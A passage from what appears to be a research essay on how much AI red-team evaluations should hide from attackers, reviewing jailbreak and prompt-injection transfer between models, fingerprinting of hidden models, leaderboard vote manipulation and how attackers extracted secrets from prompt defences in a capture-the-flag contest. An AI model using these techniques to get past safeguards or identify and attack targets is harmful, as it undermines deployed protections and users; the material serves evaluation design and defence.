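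One of their examples uses the VNI-FGSM attack on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The table gives the percentage of images that the target misclassified, so a higher number means a more successful attack.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces whether its model is defended, the attacker picks a surrogate of the same kind. The error rate is then 58.16% for an undefended model and 36.41% for a defended one, so the defender chooses the defended model.

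Now suppose the defender keeps the choice secret and uses an undefended model with probability q. The attacker's expected result depends on the surrogate:

Undefended surrogate: 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 30.01 + 28.15q

Defended surrogate: 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) = 36.41 − 1.57q

As q rises, the undefended surrogate becomes more useful and the defended one slightly less so. The attacker will pick whichever gives the higher number, so the defender does best where the two are equal:

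30.01 + 28.15q = 36.41 − 1.57q

q = 6.40 / 29.72 ≈ 0.215

If the defender uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time, the error rate is 36.07% whichever surrogate the attacker picks. Secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 of the 5,000 test images.

Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for all nine attacks on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. Announcing the choice hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points, and made no difference in the other seven. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, announcing the choice hurt the defender by 0.18 points on ImageNet and made no difference on CIFAR-10.

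It may seem odd that a defender should ever use an undefended model. The reason is that defences have a cost. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the defended models misclassified 28.34% on average and the undefended ones 24.22%. Subtracting those errors leaves only the ones that the attack added:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 33.94 points | 1.67 points |
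| Defended | 10.62 points | 8.07 points |

By this measure, the defended model is better against either surrogate, so the defender has no reason to mix models and gains nothing from secrecy. The 0.34-point gain in this example comes from occasionally using a model that is more accurate on ordinary pictures. That gain is real, but it's a narrow basis for claiming a general conflict between transparency and security.

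Secrecy matters much more when the attacker doesn't consider that the target might be defended. On CIFAR-10, the best attack developed on undefended surrogates raised the defended models' average error rate by 4.61 points. The best attack developed on a defended surrogate raised it by 17.19 points, 3.73 times as much. On ImageNet, the ratio was 2.15. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks, which used only undefended surrogates, badly underestimated these attacks.

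On CIFAR-10, the same secret helps the defender by more than 12 points against a careless attacker but doesn't help against one who thinks through the defender's options. The phishing pages and planted web instructions suggest that many real attackers don't tailor their work to a particular model. A company could reasonably expect secrecy to help somewhat against them, but not to help as much against every attacker.

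### Announcing the odds but not the draw

Even the small benefit against a careful attacker doesn't require the defender to hide its policy. Fenaux and colleagues let the transparent defender commit to one kind of model, but not to a random mixture. Only the secretive defender could randomise, so their comparison varies both secrecy and the ability to randomise.

Suppose instead that the defender announces that it uses an undefended model 21.5% of the time. The attacker still expects 36.07% from either surrogate. This is an instance of von Neumann's minimax theorem, which covers games where one side's gain is the other's loss. A player who chooses the best odds can publish them without losing anything, as long as the outcome of each draw stays secret.

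The draw resembles the key in Kerckhoffs's principle. If the company draws again for every image, the secret is easy to replace, and an attacker who learns one result can't use it to predict the next. Drawing once and keeping the same model for a year makes a much worse key, because attackers have that long to identify the model.

Secrecy without randomising doesn't achieve the same thing. A company that secretly uses the defended model every time still has an error rate of 36.41% if the attacker guesses correctly. The guess isn't hard, since an optimal attacker in this example would choose the defended surrogate about 95% of the time anyway.

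The theorem assumes that the defender has found the right odds. Suppose the company misjudges the attacks and uses an undefended model half the time. If it announces this, the attacker switches to an undefended surrogate and gets 44.1%. If it stays silent, an attacker who assumes that the model is defended gets only 35.6%. Obscurity can protect a defender from its own mistakes until attackers discover them. Fenaux and colleagues suspect that mixing several different defences would help more than mixing defended and undefended models, but the best odds would then be harder to calculate and mistakes more likely.

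### What to tell the testers

None of this shows that a lab should keep its testers ignorant. Suppose attackers who don't know how the lab's email filter works succeed in 1% of attempts, and attackers who do know succeed in 9%. If one in ten real attackers knows, the overall success rate is 1.8%. If someone publishes the details, it could rise to 9%. A lab that tested only with uninformed attackers would measure the 1% rate but couldn't estimate the other two or decide how much effort to put into keeping the details secret.

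In a 2023 talk about their paper, Apruzzese and colleagues argued that defences have value even if they work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. That is a good reason to keep the email filter. But the lab can't know the filter has this limitation unless well-informed attackers have also tried to beat it.

The lab could therefore test the email agent against attackers with different levels of knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues praise an evaluation that did this for FlowLens, a system that infers which websites people are visiting. Its developers began with attackers who didn't know the system existed. Those attackers failed, and the developers then gave attackers more knowledge and ability. For the email agent, one group might send a single email without knowing which agent will read it. A second might practise on their own subscriptions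 first, and a third might also receive the system prompt and details of the filter. The lab could then weight the results by how common it thinks each kind of attacker is, and revise the weights as it learns more without repeating the test.

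## How well attacks work on models the attacker has not seen

Suppose a lab hides its email agent and has attackers practise on a freely available model. They develop injections that work on that model 60% of the time, and the lab runs them on its agent. If they work 55% of the time on the agent, hiding it has made little difference. If they work 1% of the time, the agent may be robust, or the attackers may have practised on a model too different from it. To find out which, the lab has to let some attackers work on the agent directly.

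*SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, defines the transfer ratio as an attack's success rate on a new model divided by its success rate on the model it was developed on. The two outcomes above have ratios of 0.92 and 0.02. Only three of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that the review compares cover transfer.

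### Early claims and early failures

The belief that attacks transfer widely comes partly from work on images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) computed faint patterns that make a classifier mislabel most photographs, and found that patterns made for one network also worked well on others. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019) extended the idea to text, using short strings of words that mislead a language model whatever text surrounds them. It describes universal attacks as ones that "often transfer across models", but it cites the 2016 work on images for this.

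In 2023, Zou and colleagues used GCG, a string search method, on open models and found strings that also drew harmful answers from GPT-4, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Meade, Patel and Reddy replied in 2024 with *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. Angell, Brinkmann and He cite that paper in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025) as evidence that attacks transfer inconsistently, especially to models with heavy safety training.

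The clearest failure on unseen models involved images. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked more than 40 open models that accept both images and text. They altered an image step by step until a model answered the harmful requests that came with it. This worked on every model they attacked, usually within 500 steps, but the finished images had almost no effect on other models, even those that shared a vision component or a language model with the one attacked. An image optimised against eight models at once worked on all eight but on no others.

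In tests by Schaeffer and colleagues, attack images transferred only between near-copies of the same model. On the attacked model, the image raised a score measuring how helpfully the model answered harmful requests to about 87.5%. On versions trained on some extra data, the score rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. On a version trained for three passes through the data instead of one, it reached only about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack. Attacking eight near-copies of a target at once brought the score close to the maximum for most targets.

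Most of these images would have scored about zero in a contest with a held-out target. But attacks on each model succeeded quickly when the attacker had its weights.

### What two models have to share

Developers train language models on much the same internet text, and then on similar examples of following instructions and refusing harmful requests. Two models from different companies may therefore have the same weaknesses. If both were trained on thousands of documents in which people obey official-looking notices, a prompt injection that looks like an official notice might work on both. If both developers taught refusal mostly with plainly worded harmful requests, putting such a request inside a story might get it past both models.

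Text attacks often transfer between models when image attacks don't. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that transfer depends on whether the attack changes the input or the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which a model converts its input. Two models can give the same answers while arranging these numbers differently, so an attack that changes the input can work on both, but one that changes the representation may work on only one.

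They prove this for a simple case. Write φ(x) for a network's representation of an input x, and let the network compute its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where w is a list of weights. A second network stores Q⁻¹φ(x) and uses the weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible transformation. The two transformations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input. Any altered input that fools the first must also fool the second. But if the attacker adds a change δ directly to the representation, the first output changes by w · δ and the second by w · (Qδ). These are equal only if Q happens to preserve the direction that matters.

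If Q is a random rotation or reflection of H numbers, an attack that is optimal for the first network has an effect on the second that is, on average, about √(2/(πH)) times as large. The attack is also equally likely to push the second network's output in the intended direction or the opposite one. When H is 4,096, the average size of the effect is about 1.2% of the original.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, but their experiments support the same conclusion. They developed text strings on pairs of models from a collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had attacked with images. A single attack's success rate could range from 0% to 100% across the 14 models outside the pair. Strings did somewhat better on models built on the same language model. Since similar models gave opposite results for text and images, the type of attack explains the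 difference better than the choice of models.

In these vision-language models, an image passes through a connector that developers train separately for each model. Gupta and colleagues think the image therefore reaches the language model as a change to its internal numbers. When they optimised the connector's output instead of the image, the attacks did transfer to other models.

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that images give the attacker too much freedom. There are roughly 10^100 possible strings of the length GCG uses, but about 10^2,000,000 possible images of the size they tested, so an attacker searching over images has far more ways to exploit one model's quirks. This may contribute, but the attacks after the connector also had an enormous number of possibilities, and they transferred.

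Attacks on a model's internal representations can also transfer to another model if the two are similar enough internally. Gupta and colleagues optimised "soft prompts", which are lists of numbers fed into a model in place of words. These mostly failed on independently developed language models, but consistently transferred among 13 versions of one small Llama model, each given different extra training.

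### Measuring and creating similarity

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity between models predicts how well ordinary text jailbreaks transfer between them. They gave 20 open models 10,000 harmless prompts and counted two models as similar if they represented the same prompts as alike. They then combined 33 jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests and ran the resulting 10,329 prompts ten times on each model.

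When two models were highly similar, a prompt's average score on one was always a good predictor of whether it would succeed on the other. This was also true of some dissimilar pairs, but similarity and predictive accuracy were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Models with similar representations might also have similar safety training, so this correlation doesn't show that similar representations cause transfer. To test whether they do, Angell and colleagues made models more similar by training one, the student, on another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. In one of three pairs, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that were strong on the student then transferred better to the model it had copied.

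This method requires the target's answers but not its name. An attacker with enough queries to "Model C" could ask it harmless questions, train a copy on the answers, and practise attacks on the copy. Hiding the name wouldn't prevent this, but limiting queries would. If the model is already on sale, an attacker who is told its name but gets no queries in the test could collect the answers elsewhere.

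Angell and colleagues averaged their results over both directions of transfer. Attacks might often transfer from model A to model B but rarely from B to A, and the average would not show this.

### The Arena's transfer experiment

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena has results for transfer in each direction. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues selected up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on all 13 models from the competition and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 without step-by-step reasoning. For models that could not process images, they ran only 2,449 of the attacks.

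| Target | Share of attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning (new) | 35% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (new) | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |

These rates are much higher than the competition's 0.5% to 8.5% per chat because every attack had already worked at least once. No participant could have practised on Gemini 3 Pro, so it is the closest to a true held-out target, and about 430 of the attacks still worked on it.

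The totals also depend on where the attacks came from. The collection includes 344 attacks that had broken Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 44 that had broken Opus. Dziemian and colleagues therefore also report success by source:

| Model the attacks had broken | Attacks | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% on Opus, over 10% on all others |
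| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% on Opus, 1% on Sonnet, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

CAISI summarises the pattern as transfer from more robust models to less robust ones, "but not the other way around".

The 2.5% success rate on Opus overstates how well other models' attacks worked on it, because it includes reruns of 44 attacks that had already broken Opus. The rate represents about 67 successes. At least 22 of the 44 reruns succeeded, as did at least 18 of Sonnet's 150 attacks. That leaves at most about 27 successes among the 2,485 attacks from the 11 other models, or 1.1%.

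### Attacks that fail on their own source

Many attacks that had broken a model failed when Dziemian and colleagues reran them on the same model. At least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, and the rates for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL were similar.

Some failures are to be expected because a model can respond differently to the same input each time, and the researchers selected only successful attacks. An attack that works one time in ten would enter the collection if its inventor submitted it after a lucky try, but it would fail nine reruns in ten.

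Transfer rates should therefore be compared with the rerun rate rather than with 100%. If attacks that worked on Qwen succeed 64% of the time on another vulnerable model, they may be doing about as well there as on Qwen itself. If exactly half of the attacks that worked on Opus worked again on Opus, their transfer ratios on other models would range from 0.88 to 1.62. Ratios above 1 are easy to get by moving attacks from a very robust model to a weak one, although the 2026 review of jailbreak research calls them uncommon.

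### How much the zero proves

None of Qwen's 276 attacks appears to have worked on Opus, but that doesn't prove that their success rate is exactly zero. If every attack independently had a probability p of working, the chance of 276 failures would be (1 − p)^276. The upper end of a 95% confidence interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%:

(1 − p)^276 = 0.025

p ≈ 1.3%

The published percentages are whole numbers, so 0% could conceal a single success. In that case, the upper limit would be about 2.0%.

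Even if each injection had only a 1.3% chance of working, an attacker who sent Opus 50 different ones would succeed at least once about half the time.

The limit is also somewhat too low, because near-identical attacks and attacks by the same few prolific participants are not independent. It also depends on which scenarios are counted. In the competition's two main waves, attackers broke Opus in only 13 of 37 scenarios. If the Qwen attacks were spread evenly across scenarios, about 97 of them were in those 13, and the upper limit for those scenarios alone would be 3.7%.

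Scenarios may also explain part of the 44–81% in the other direction. Opus's attacks can come only from scenarios in which somebody broke it, and those scenarios may be easier to attack on every model. Comparing Opus's and Qwen's attacks within the same scenarios would show how much of the gap comes from the attacks themselves.

Dziemian and colleagues point out that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, which may inflate the measured transfer rate. For example, someone might have refined an injection on five weaker models before trying it on Opus.

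Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0% versus at least 44%. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler possibility is that some attacks are stronger than others and some models are more resistant. Attacks that work on Opus would then usually work on Qwen, while most attacks that work on Qwen would be too weak for Opus, even if both groups of attacks exploited the same kind of weakness.

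Related models also share particular weaknesses, so strength can't be the whole explanation. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks in the 2025 challenge transferred well between Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. In the Arena, Sonnet was the only other model whose attacks succeeded on Opus more than 10% of the time.

### What this does to a hidden-target test

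Arena participants who could query Opus under an alias broke it about 60 times. If a team could have practised only on Qwen3 VL and had then submitted its 276 successful attacks against a hidden Opus, it would have scored about zero, and the organisers might have concluded that Opus was secure.

If the lab's email agent is more robust than the models its attackers practise on, a test in which they can't query the agent will probably make it look safer than it is. Hiding the agent should make much less difference if it is weaker than the practice models. The lab may not know before the test which case applies, and it can't tell from a low success rate.

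This is more of a problem for held-out targets than for name masking. The attackers who broke Opus didn't know its name either, but they could see its replies and adjust their attacks.

A low success rate per attack can also be misleading if real attackers can try many. The organisers of the 2025 challenge built a collection of 4,700 successful attacks and tested it on 19 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that one attack broke a model in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and that ten were enough in nearly all scenarios for most models. The collection also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the challenge.

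### Strong and weak practice models in other studies

Several studies from 2026 also find that attacks transfer better in one direction than the other. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) describes an attacking program that learns from a target's replies over a conversation. The program applies a learned strategy to new models rather than a fixed text. It transferred less well when trained on a model with weaker safety training, and better when trained on stronger models. Training it on gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.1 8B together improved transfer substantially further.

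*Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested reworded quiz questions on models that reason step by step. Questions developed on OpenAI's o4-mini transferred well to Qwen2.5-Max. Questions developed on Qwen2.5-Max transferred less well to o4-mini, where the success rate fell to 40% on one of three question sets. The paper attributes the difference to OpenAI's stronger safety training, but it tested only one pair of models that differed in this way.

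*ICON* (2026), which presents a jailbreak that builds up over several messages, reports some of the highest transfer rates. Prompts that had broken Claude 4.5 succeeded 95.9% of the time on GPT-4o and 92.3% on Llama 4. These rates fit the Arena's pattern, including its zero, if Claude 4.5 was the hardest of the three models to break. Prompts that had broken GPT-4o succeeded less often on Qwen-Max, at 67.9%.

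### Where the results conflict

The studies' results conflict more clearly when attacks developed on open models are used against leading closed ones. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) describes a program that evolves simulated conversations to prepare a model for a harmful request. Among open models, its attacks transferred better in some directions than in others. But attacks developed on one open model succeeded at high rates against closed models from other developers, without adaptation. The paper recommends larger open models as practice targets.

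*JailBound* and the Arena tested the same closed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. JailBound's two sets of prompts, developed on Qwen 2.5 14B, succeeded on Sonnet 16.1% and 25.5% of the time. In the Arena, attacks that had broken a much larger Qwen model succeeded on Sonnet 1% of the time.

The Arena's requirement that the agent hide the harmful action explains some of the gap between 1% and 20.8%. When Sonnet took the harmful action during the competition, its reply met the concealment criteria about 37% of the time. Dropping the requirement might therefore raise the 1% to about 2.7%, still far below 20.8%.

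The number of tries can make a larger difference. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack once per model, whereas Angell and colleagues sampled ten replies and counted the attack as a success if any of them passed. Angell and colleagues also found that weaker automated judges often count harmless replies as successful jailbreaks because they aren't refusals. These judges overstate how well attacks transfer, especially when an attack confuses the new model instead of persuading it.

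The most important difference may be the task. Many different replies can count as a successful jailbreak, whereas an injection in the Arena had to trigger one particular action. Developers may also train their models differently against jailbreaks and injections. Both results could be correct, since Sonnet may be good at ignoring instructions in an email but worse at refusing a cleverly worded request from its user.

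To separate these explanations, researchers could take jailbreaks and injections developed on the same open model and test them on Sonnet, with the same number of tries and equally strict judges. They should also test attacks developed on Sonnet, because only those would show how much the attackers lost by practising on another model.

Until then, organisers who need to hide a target can at least choose better practice models. The results suggest that robust models from several developers work better than a single weak one. A lab whose own model is the most robust available will find this harder, because it has no stronger model to give its attackers. Apart from attacks developed on Opus itself, the attacks that worked best on Opus were developed on Sonnet, a closely related model that the same company had already released.

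## Whether a target's identity can be kept secret

Attackers benefit from knowing which company made their target, because they can then practise on a closely related model. If the organisers won't tell them, they may be able to work it out from the target's replies. If this is easy to do, secrecy only gives an advantage to the attackers who do it, without protecting the model or keeping the test blind.

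### Identifying a model from its answers

The obvious way to identify a model is to ask it what it is. A wrong answer identifies the model just as well as a right one if the model gives it consistently. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) found that few models can name themselves correctly and that many give a wrong name. Two small open models answered that they came from OpenAI, probably because their developers had trained them on text from OpenAI's models. Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly answered Phi.

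Their tool, LLMmap, builds on this. The researchers looked for questions that different models answer differently, but that each model answers similarly whatever its system prompt. Besides questions about the model itself, they considered harmful requests (because models word their refusals differently), mildly controversial questions, and messages that mix languages. From about 50 candidates, a search program picked eight that worked well together. The researchers put these to 42 models, each in 75 set-ups with varying system prompts and levels of randomness, and trained a small classifier on the replies.

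The classifier identified the right model about 90% of the time after three questions and 95% of the time after eight, on set-ups whose system prompts were not in its training data. Random guessing would have been right 2.4% of the time.

Longer system prompts make the target model much harder to identify. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) tested LLMmap on services with 18 different system prompts, many of them long, like those companies write for coding or shopping assistants. LLMmap picked the right model out of 27 only 36.6% of the time. One safety filter also flagged three of LLMmap's eight questions as prompt injections and would have stopped them.

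Li and colleagues' own method starts by asking the hidden model an ordinary question that suits the service, such as a product comparison for a shopping assistant. They ask every candidate model the same question and also give each candidate the first part of the hidden model's answer to continue. They ask the hidden model and the candidates a follow-up question as well. The candidate whose text most resembles the hidden model's is the likely match. Each starting question takes two queries to the hidden model, and using three starting questions costs about $0.04 in total.

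| Method | Candidates | Queries to the hidden model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 27 | 0 | 3.7% |
| AdaptPrint | 27 | 2 | 62% |
| AdaptPrint | 27 | 4 | 75.5% |
| AdaptPrint | 27 | 6 | 80.6% |
| LLMmap, long system prompts | 27 | 8 | 36.6% |
| LLMmap, its developers' test | 42 | 8 | 95% |

Fingerprinting has done worse in other tests. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace 22 models to their parent models, and LLMmap ranked the right parent first for only five. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to recognise model families from the number of word fragments that a service reports for each message. The method was perfect on the data used to develop it. On new data it could judge only half the cases, and it detected half of the true matches among those, which suggests that people who identify models can overfit just as attackers can.

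These methods need sample replies from the candidates, so they can't identify exactly which model is the target if nobody outside the lab has used it. They may still reveal its developer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes asking 78 unreleased models, listed under aliases on a public leaderboard, who they were. Their answers linked 64 of them to ten developers.

### Recognising models on a voting leaderboard

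Users of that leaderboard, Chatbot Arena (unrelated to the prompt-injection Arena), see two anonymous replies to the same message and choose the better one. The rankings depend on voters not knowing which model wrote which reply, because someone who can recognise a model can vote for it every time it appears.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) shows how easily a model can be recognized from its replies. The researchers collected 50 replies from each of 22 models to each of many questions, and trained a simple word-counting classifier for each question. With well-chosen questions, the classifier could tell a given model's replies from other models' more than 95% of the time. Even a classifier using only the length of a reply was right about 70% of the time. The researchers estimated that building a detector would cost $440.

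The 95% is for deciding whether a reply came from one particular model, when half the replies did. In a contest with 13 equally likely models, a detector that is right 95% of the time for both kinds of reply would also flag 5% of the replies from the other 12. A flagged reply would therefore come from the suspected model with probability

0.95 / (0.95 + 12 × 0.05) ≈ 61%

If a second reply is also flagged, and the detector's errors are independent, the probability rises to

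0.95² / (0.95² + 12 × 0.05²) ≈ 97%

Choosing the question helps, but people can also recognise models from replies to questions they didn't choose. In *InterPol*, Cho and Kim (2026) trained a language model to pick out one model's reply from a pair. On real messages from Chatbot Arena users, it was right 91% of the time for GPT-4o, 95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while a method based on counting words scored 71%, 85% and 89%. The trained model did almost as well when it saw the replies without the messages, so the clues were mostly in how the models write.

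The 2025 study of leaderboard manipulation proposes several countermeasures, some of which Chatbot Arena already had: logins, limits on how often each account can vote, puzzles to block bots, and a ban on reused questions. The site could also publish slightly altered rankings, so that a manipulator who copied them to make the rest of their votes look ordinary would stand out. Chatbot Arena also discards votes in which a model has named itself.

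Most of these measures work by making each vote more expensive. In the study's simulations, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes. If the site rejected repeated questions, the manipulator would need a new detector for each vote. Each detector would cost about $2.20, for a total of about $6,900.

This would do little to protect a red-team evaluation, because an attacker who spends three weeks on "Model C" only has to recognise it once. Chatbot Arena draws new models for every comparison, so a manipulator there has to recognise the model thousands of times.

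### When the method or the defence is hidden

A NeurIPS 2024 contest, *Erasing the Invisible*, came close to being an experiment on hiding a method. Companies can watermark an image by embedding a faint signal that only someone with a secret key can detect. Teams tried to remove watermarks from 300 images in each of two tracks without visibly damaging the pictures. The organisers told teams which watermarking methods they faced in one track, though not the exact settings, and gave them no information about the methods in the other.

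The same team won both tracks. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that 3.7% of the team's images still had a detectable watermark when they knew the watermarking method, and 4.3% when they didn't. The difference is about two images, well within chance.

When the methods were disclosed, the team could build an attack to remove each of the two watermarks. They trained a network on pairs of images carrying opposite hidden messages for one, and shifted each picture seven pixels sideways for the other. In the hidden track, they looked for traces left by the watermarks. Some images had marks near the border, and others had circles or squares in their frequency patterns (which show an image's repeating detail). They sorted the images into four groups, including one with no visible traces, and tuned a separate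 attack for each.

Hiding the method seems to have given them more work but barely reduced their success. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the tracks used different images and possibly different watermarks. Another team that finished in the top three of both tracks left 12.7% of watermarks detectable with the method disclosed and 6.3% with it hidden. Disclosure is unlikely to have hurt that team, so the hidden track may have been easier. Both tracks also let teams check their scores up to five times a day.

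An earlier image defence, AI-Guardian, relied more directly on a secret. Its developers trained a classifier to scramble its labels in a particular way when an image contained a secret pattern. They added the pattern to every incoming image and unscrambled the answer, expecting this to disrupt an attacker's alterations. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini recovered the pattern and the scrambling by querying the classifier, and cut its accuracy under attack from a claimed 98% to 8%. Secrets like these don't meet the condition that queries should reveal nothing about them.

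The capture-the-flag contest at SaTML 2024, a machine-learning security conference, tested whether people could do the same to defences for language models. Teams first built defences to stop GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 70B from revealing a six-character secret in its system prompt. Each defence consisted of extra instructions and, optionally, output filters. The organisers accepted 44 defences that left the models useful for ordinary questions.

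Other teams then attacked the defences. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* that attackers knew the general rules for building a defence but could not see any defence's instructions or filters. In a reconnaissance phase, they could chat with every defence without limit, but practice secrets replaced the real ones. In the scored phase, a correct guess earned 1,050 base points minus 50 for each chat, so a team that needed 21 chats got no base points. Each team also had only ten guesses at each secret.

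None of the 44 defences held against every team. Attackers extracted a secret in about 4% of the 137,063 chats, and the most successful had worked out exactly how the defences operated. Several defences planted fake secrets, which attackers extracted one by one and then told the model to ignore. Others changed the capitalisation of the output, so attackers had the model describe each character. Some defences responded differently when a message contained the true secret, which let attackers check an answer without using up a guess.

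Although the scored phase allowed few queries, unlimited practice beforehand had already revealed most of what the organisers were hiding. Debenedetti and colleagues had no comparison group of attackers who could read the defences, so the contest can't show how much the secrecy slowed attackers down. It does show that attackers can still break a hidden defence if they can practise on it.

### How many queries secrecy can survive

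Suppose attackers who know the name of the lab's chat model succeed in 6% of chats, and those who don't succeed in 3%. An attacker can spend six chats on identifying the model, with an 80% chance of getting it right, roughly AdaptPrint's accuracy. If a wrong answer does no harm, the success rate in the remaining chats is

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 3% = 5.4%

The table gives the expected number of successes for attackers with different numbers of chats.

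| Chats allowed | Told the name | Not told, doesn't try to find out | Not told, spends six chats finding out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.15 | – |
| 20 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 54 |

Attackers with at least 14 chats get more successes if they use some of them to identify the model. With five chats, secrecy halves an attacker's successes. With 1,000, it reduces a competent attacker's successes by about a tenth, or by less if the attacker uses a few more chats for identification. Attackers who don't try to identify the model still lose half. The overall success rate then depends partly on how many attackers thought to identify the model, which is unrelated to how secure the model is.

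Attackers who can't query the model can't fingerprint it, but they can still guess which model it is, as the participant at CLAS 2024 complained. Scores can help them guess. Suppose the hidden target is one of eight models, and a team has sets of prompts that each work on some of the eight and fail on the others. If each score rules out half the remaining models, three scores are enough to identify the target. Secrecy is therefore safest when attackers submit finished work once and see no scores until the end.

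The lab's email agent is close to that case if it never replies to strangers. The lab's chat model is at the other extreme, because anyone can talk to it for as long as they like.

### What organisers can do and what it costs

Organisers can make identification harder in several ways:

- They can give each participant different aliases, as the Arena did, although participants can still share the questions that reveal a model. This costs little, except that the organisers can't publish running results by alias.
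- They can limit queries. A limit low enough to protect the name would also cripple attacks that take dozens of tries to develop, as they did in Microsoft's email contest. The organisers would also need to check identities to stop people from opening extra accounts.
- They can remove the model's descriptions of itself. Deleting every mention of a company such as Google would also damage honest replies, and attackers can ask for the name in code.
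- They can withhold technical details such as word counts and word probabilities. This is cheap, but some automated attacks need the probabilities.
- They can switch between models behind one alias. Li and colleagues expect this to make fingerprinting less reliable. It would also ruin attacks that build up over several messages, and attackers couldn't use what they had learned about one model on the next.

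Filtering more than the model's name out of replies soon becomes self-defeating. Pasquini and colleagues tried replacing any reply that named a model or developer, or that contained a typical refusal, with a reply from a randomly chosen model. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but switching to other kinds of question restored most of it. Thirty ordinary requests, such as rewriting a sentence, were also enough to identify models about 90% of the time, and no filter could block those without making the model useless. Hiding refusals would be even worse in a red-team evaluation, because attackers need to see them to know whether an attack has failed.

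Organisers might instead have a second model reword every reply. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) provides the closest evidence. It studies how a dishonest provider could pass off a small model as a larger one. When the small model's replies were reworded, LLMmap misidentified it as the larger one in 0% to 40% of tests, depending on the model family. Retraining the small model to imitate the larger one worked 76% to 95% of the time within a family, but only 0% to 6% across families. Impersonating a particular model is harder than becoming unrecognisable, so rewording may hide a target's identity better than these figures suggest. But rewording would prevent attackers from seeing what the target wrote, and retraining would mean they tested a different model from the one the lab plans to release.

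Organisers can check whether masking worked by asking participants, at the end of a contest, to name each model they attacked and say how sure they were. With 13 models, random guesses would be right about 8% of the time. If participants were right 40% of the time, the masking would have failed for many of them. The organisers could then estimate how much knowing the name helps by comparing the attack success rates of participants who guessed right and wrong. This could overstate the benefit, because skilled attackers may be better at both guessing and attacking.

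## What software security learned from open and closed testing

Software companies were deciding what to tell attackers long before AI labs were, because they pay outsiders to break into their systems.

### Who knows what in a penetration test

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system. NIST's 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* distinguishes what the testers know about the system from whether its defenders know about the test.

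In an external test, the testers start outside the organisation's network and collect what they can from public sources, such as domain registrations and newsgroup posts. In an internal test, they act as a trusted employee or an intruder who has already got in. They usually start with an ordinary user's access and information, but the organisation may give them as much as an administrator has. If the same people run both tests, they usually do the external one first, because the internal test would teach them things a real outsider wouldn't know and make the external results less valid.

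The lab could use the same order. Its attackers might spend a week on "Model C", then learn the model's name and how its filters work, and continue for two more weeks. The lab would get success rates from the same people before and after they learned these details. Practice would also raise the later rate, so the lab would need a second group that knew the details from the first day.

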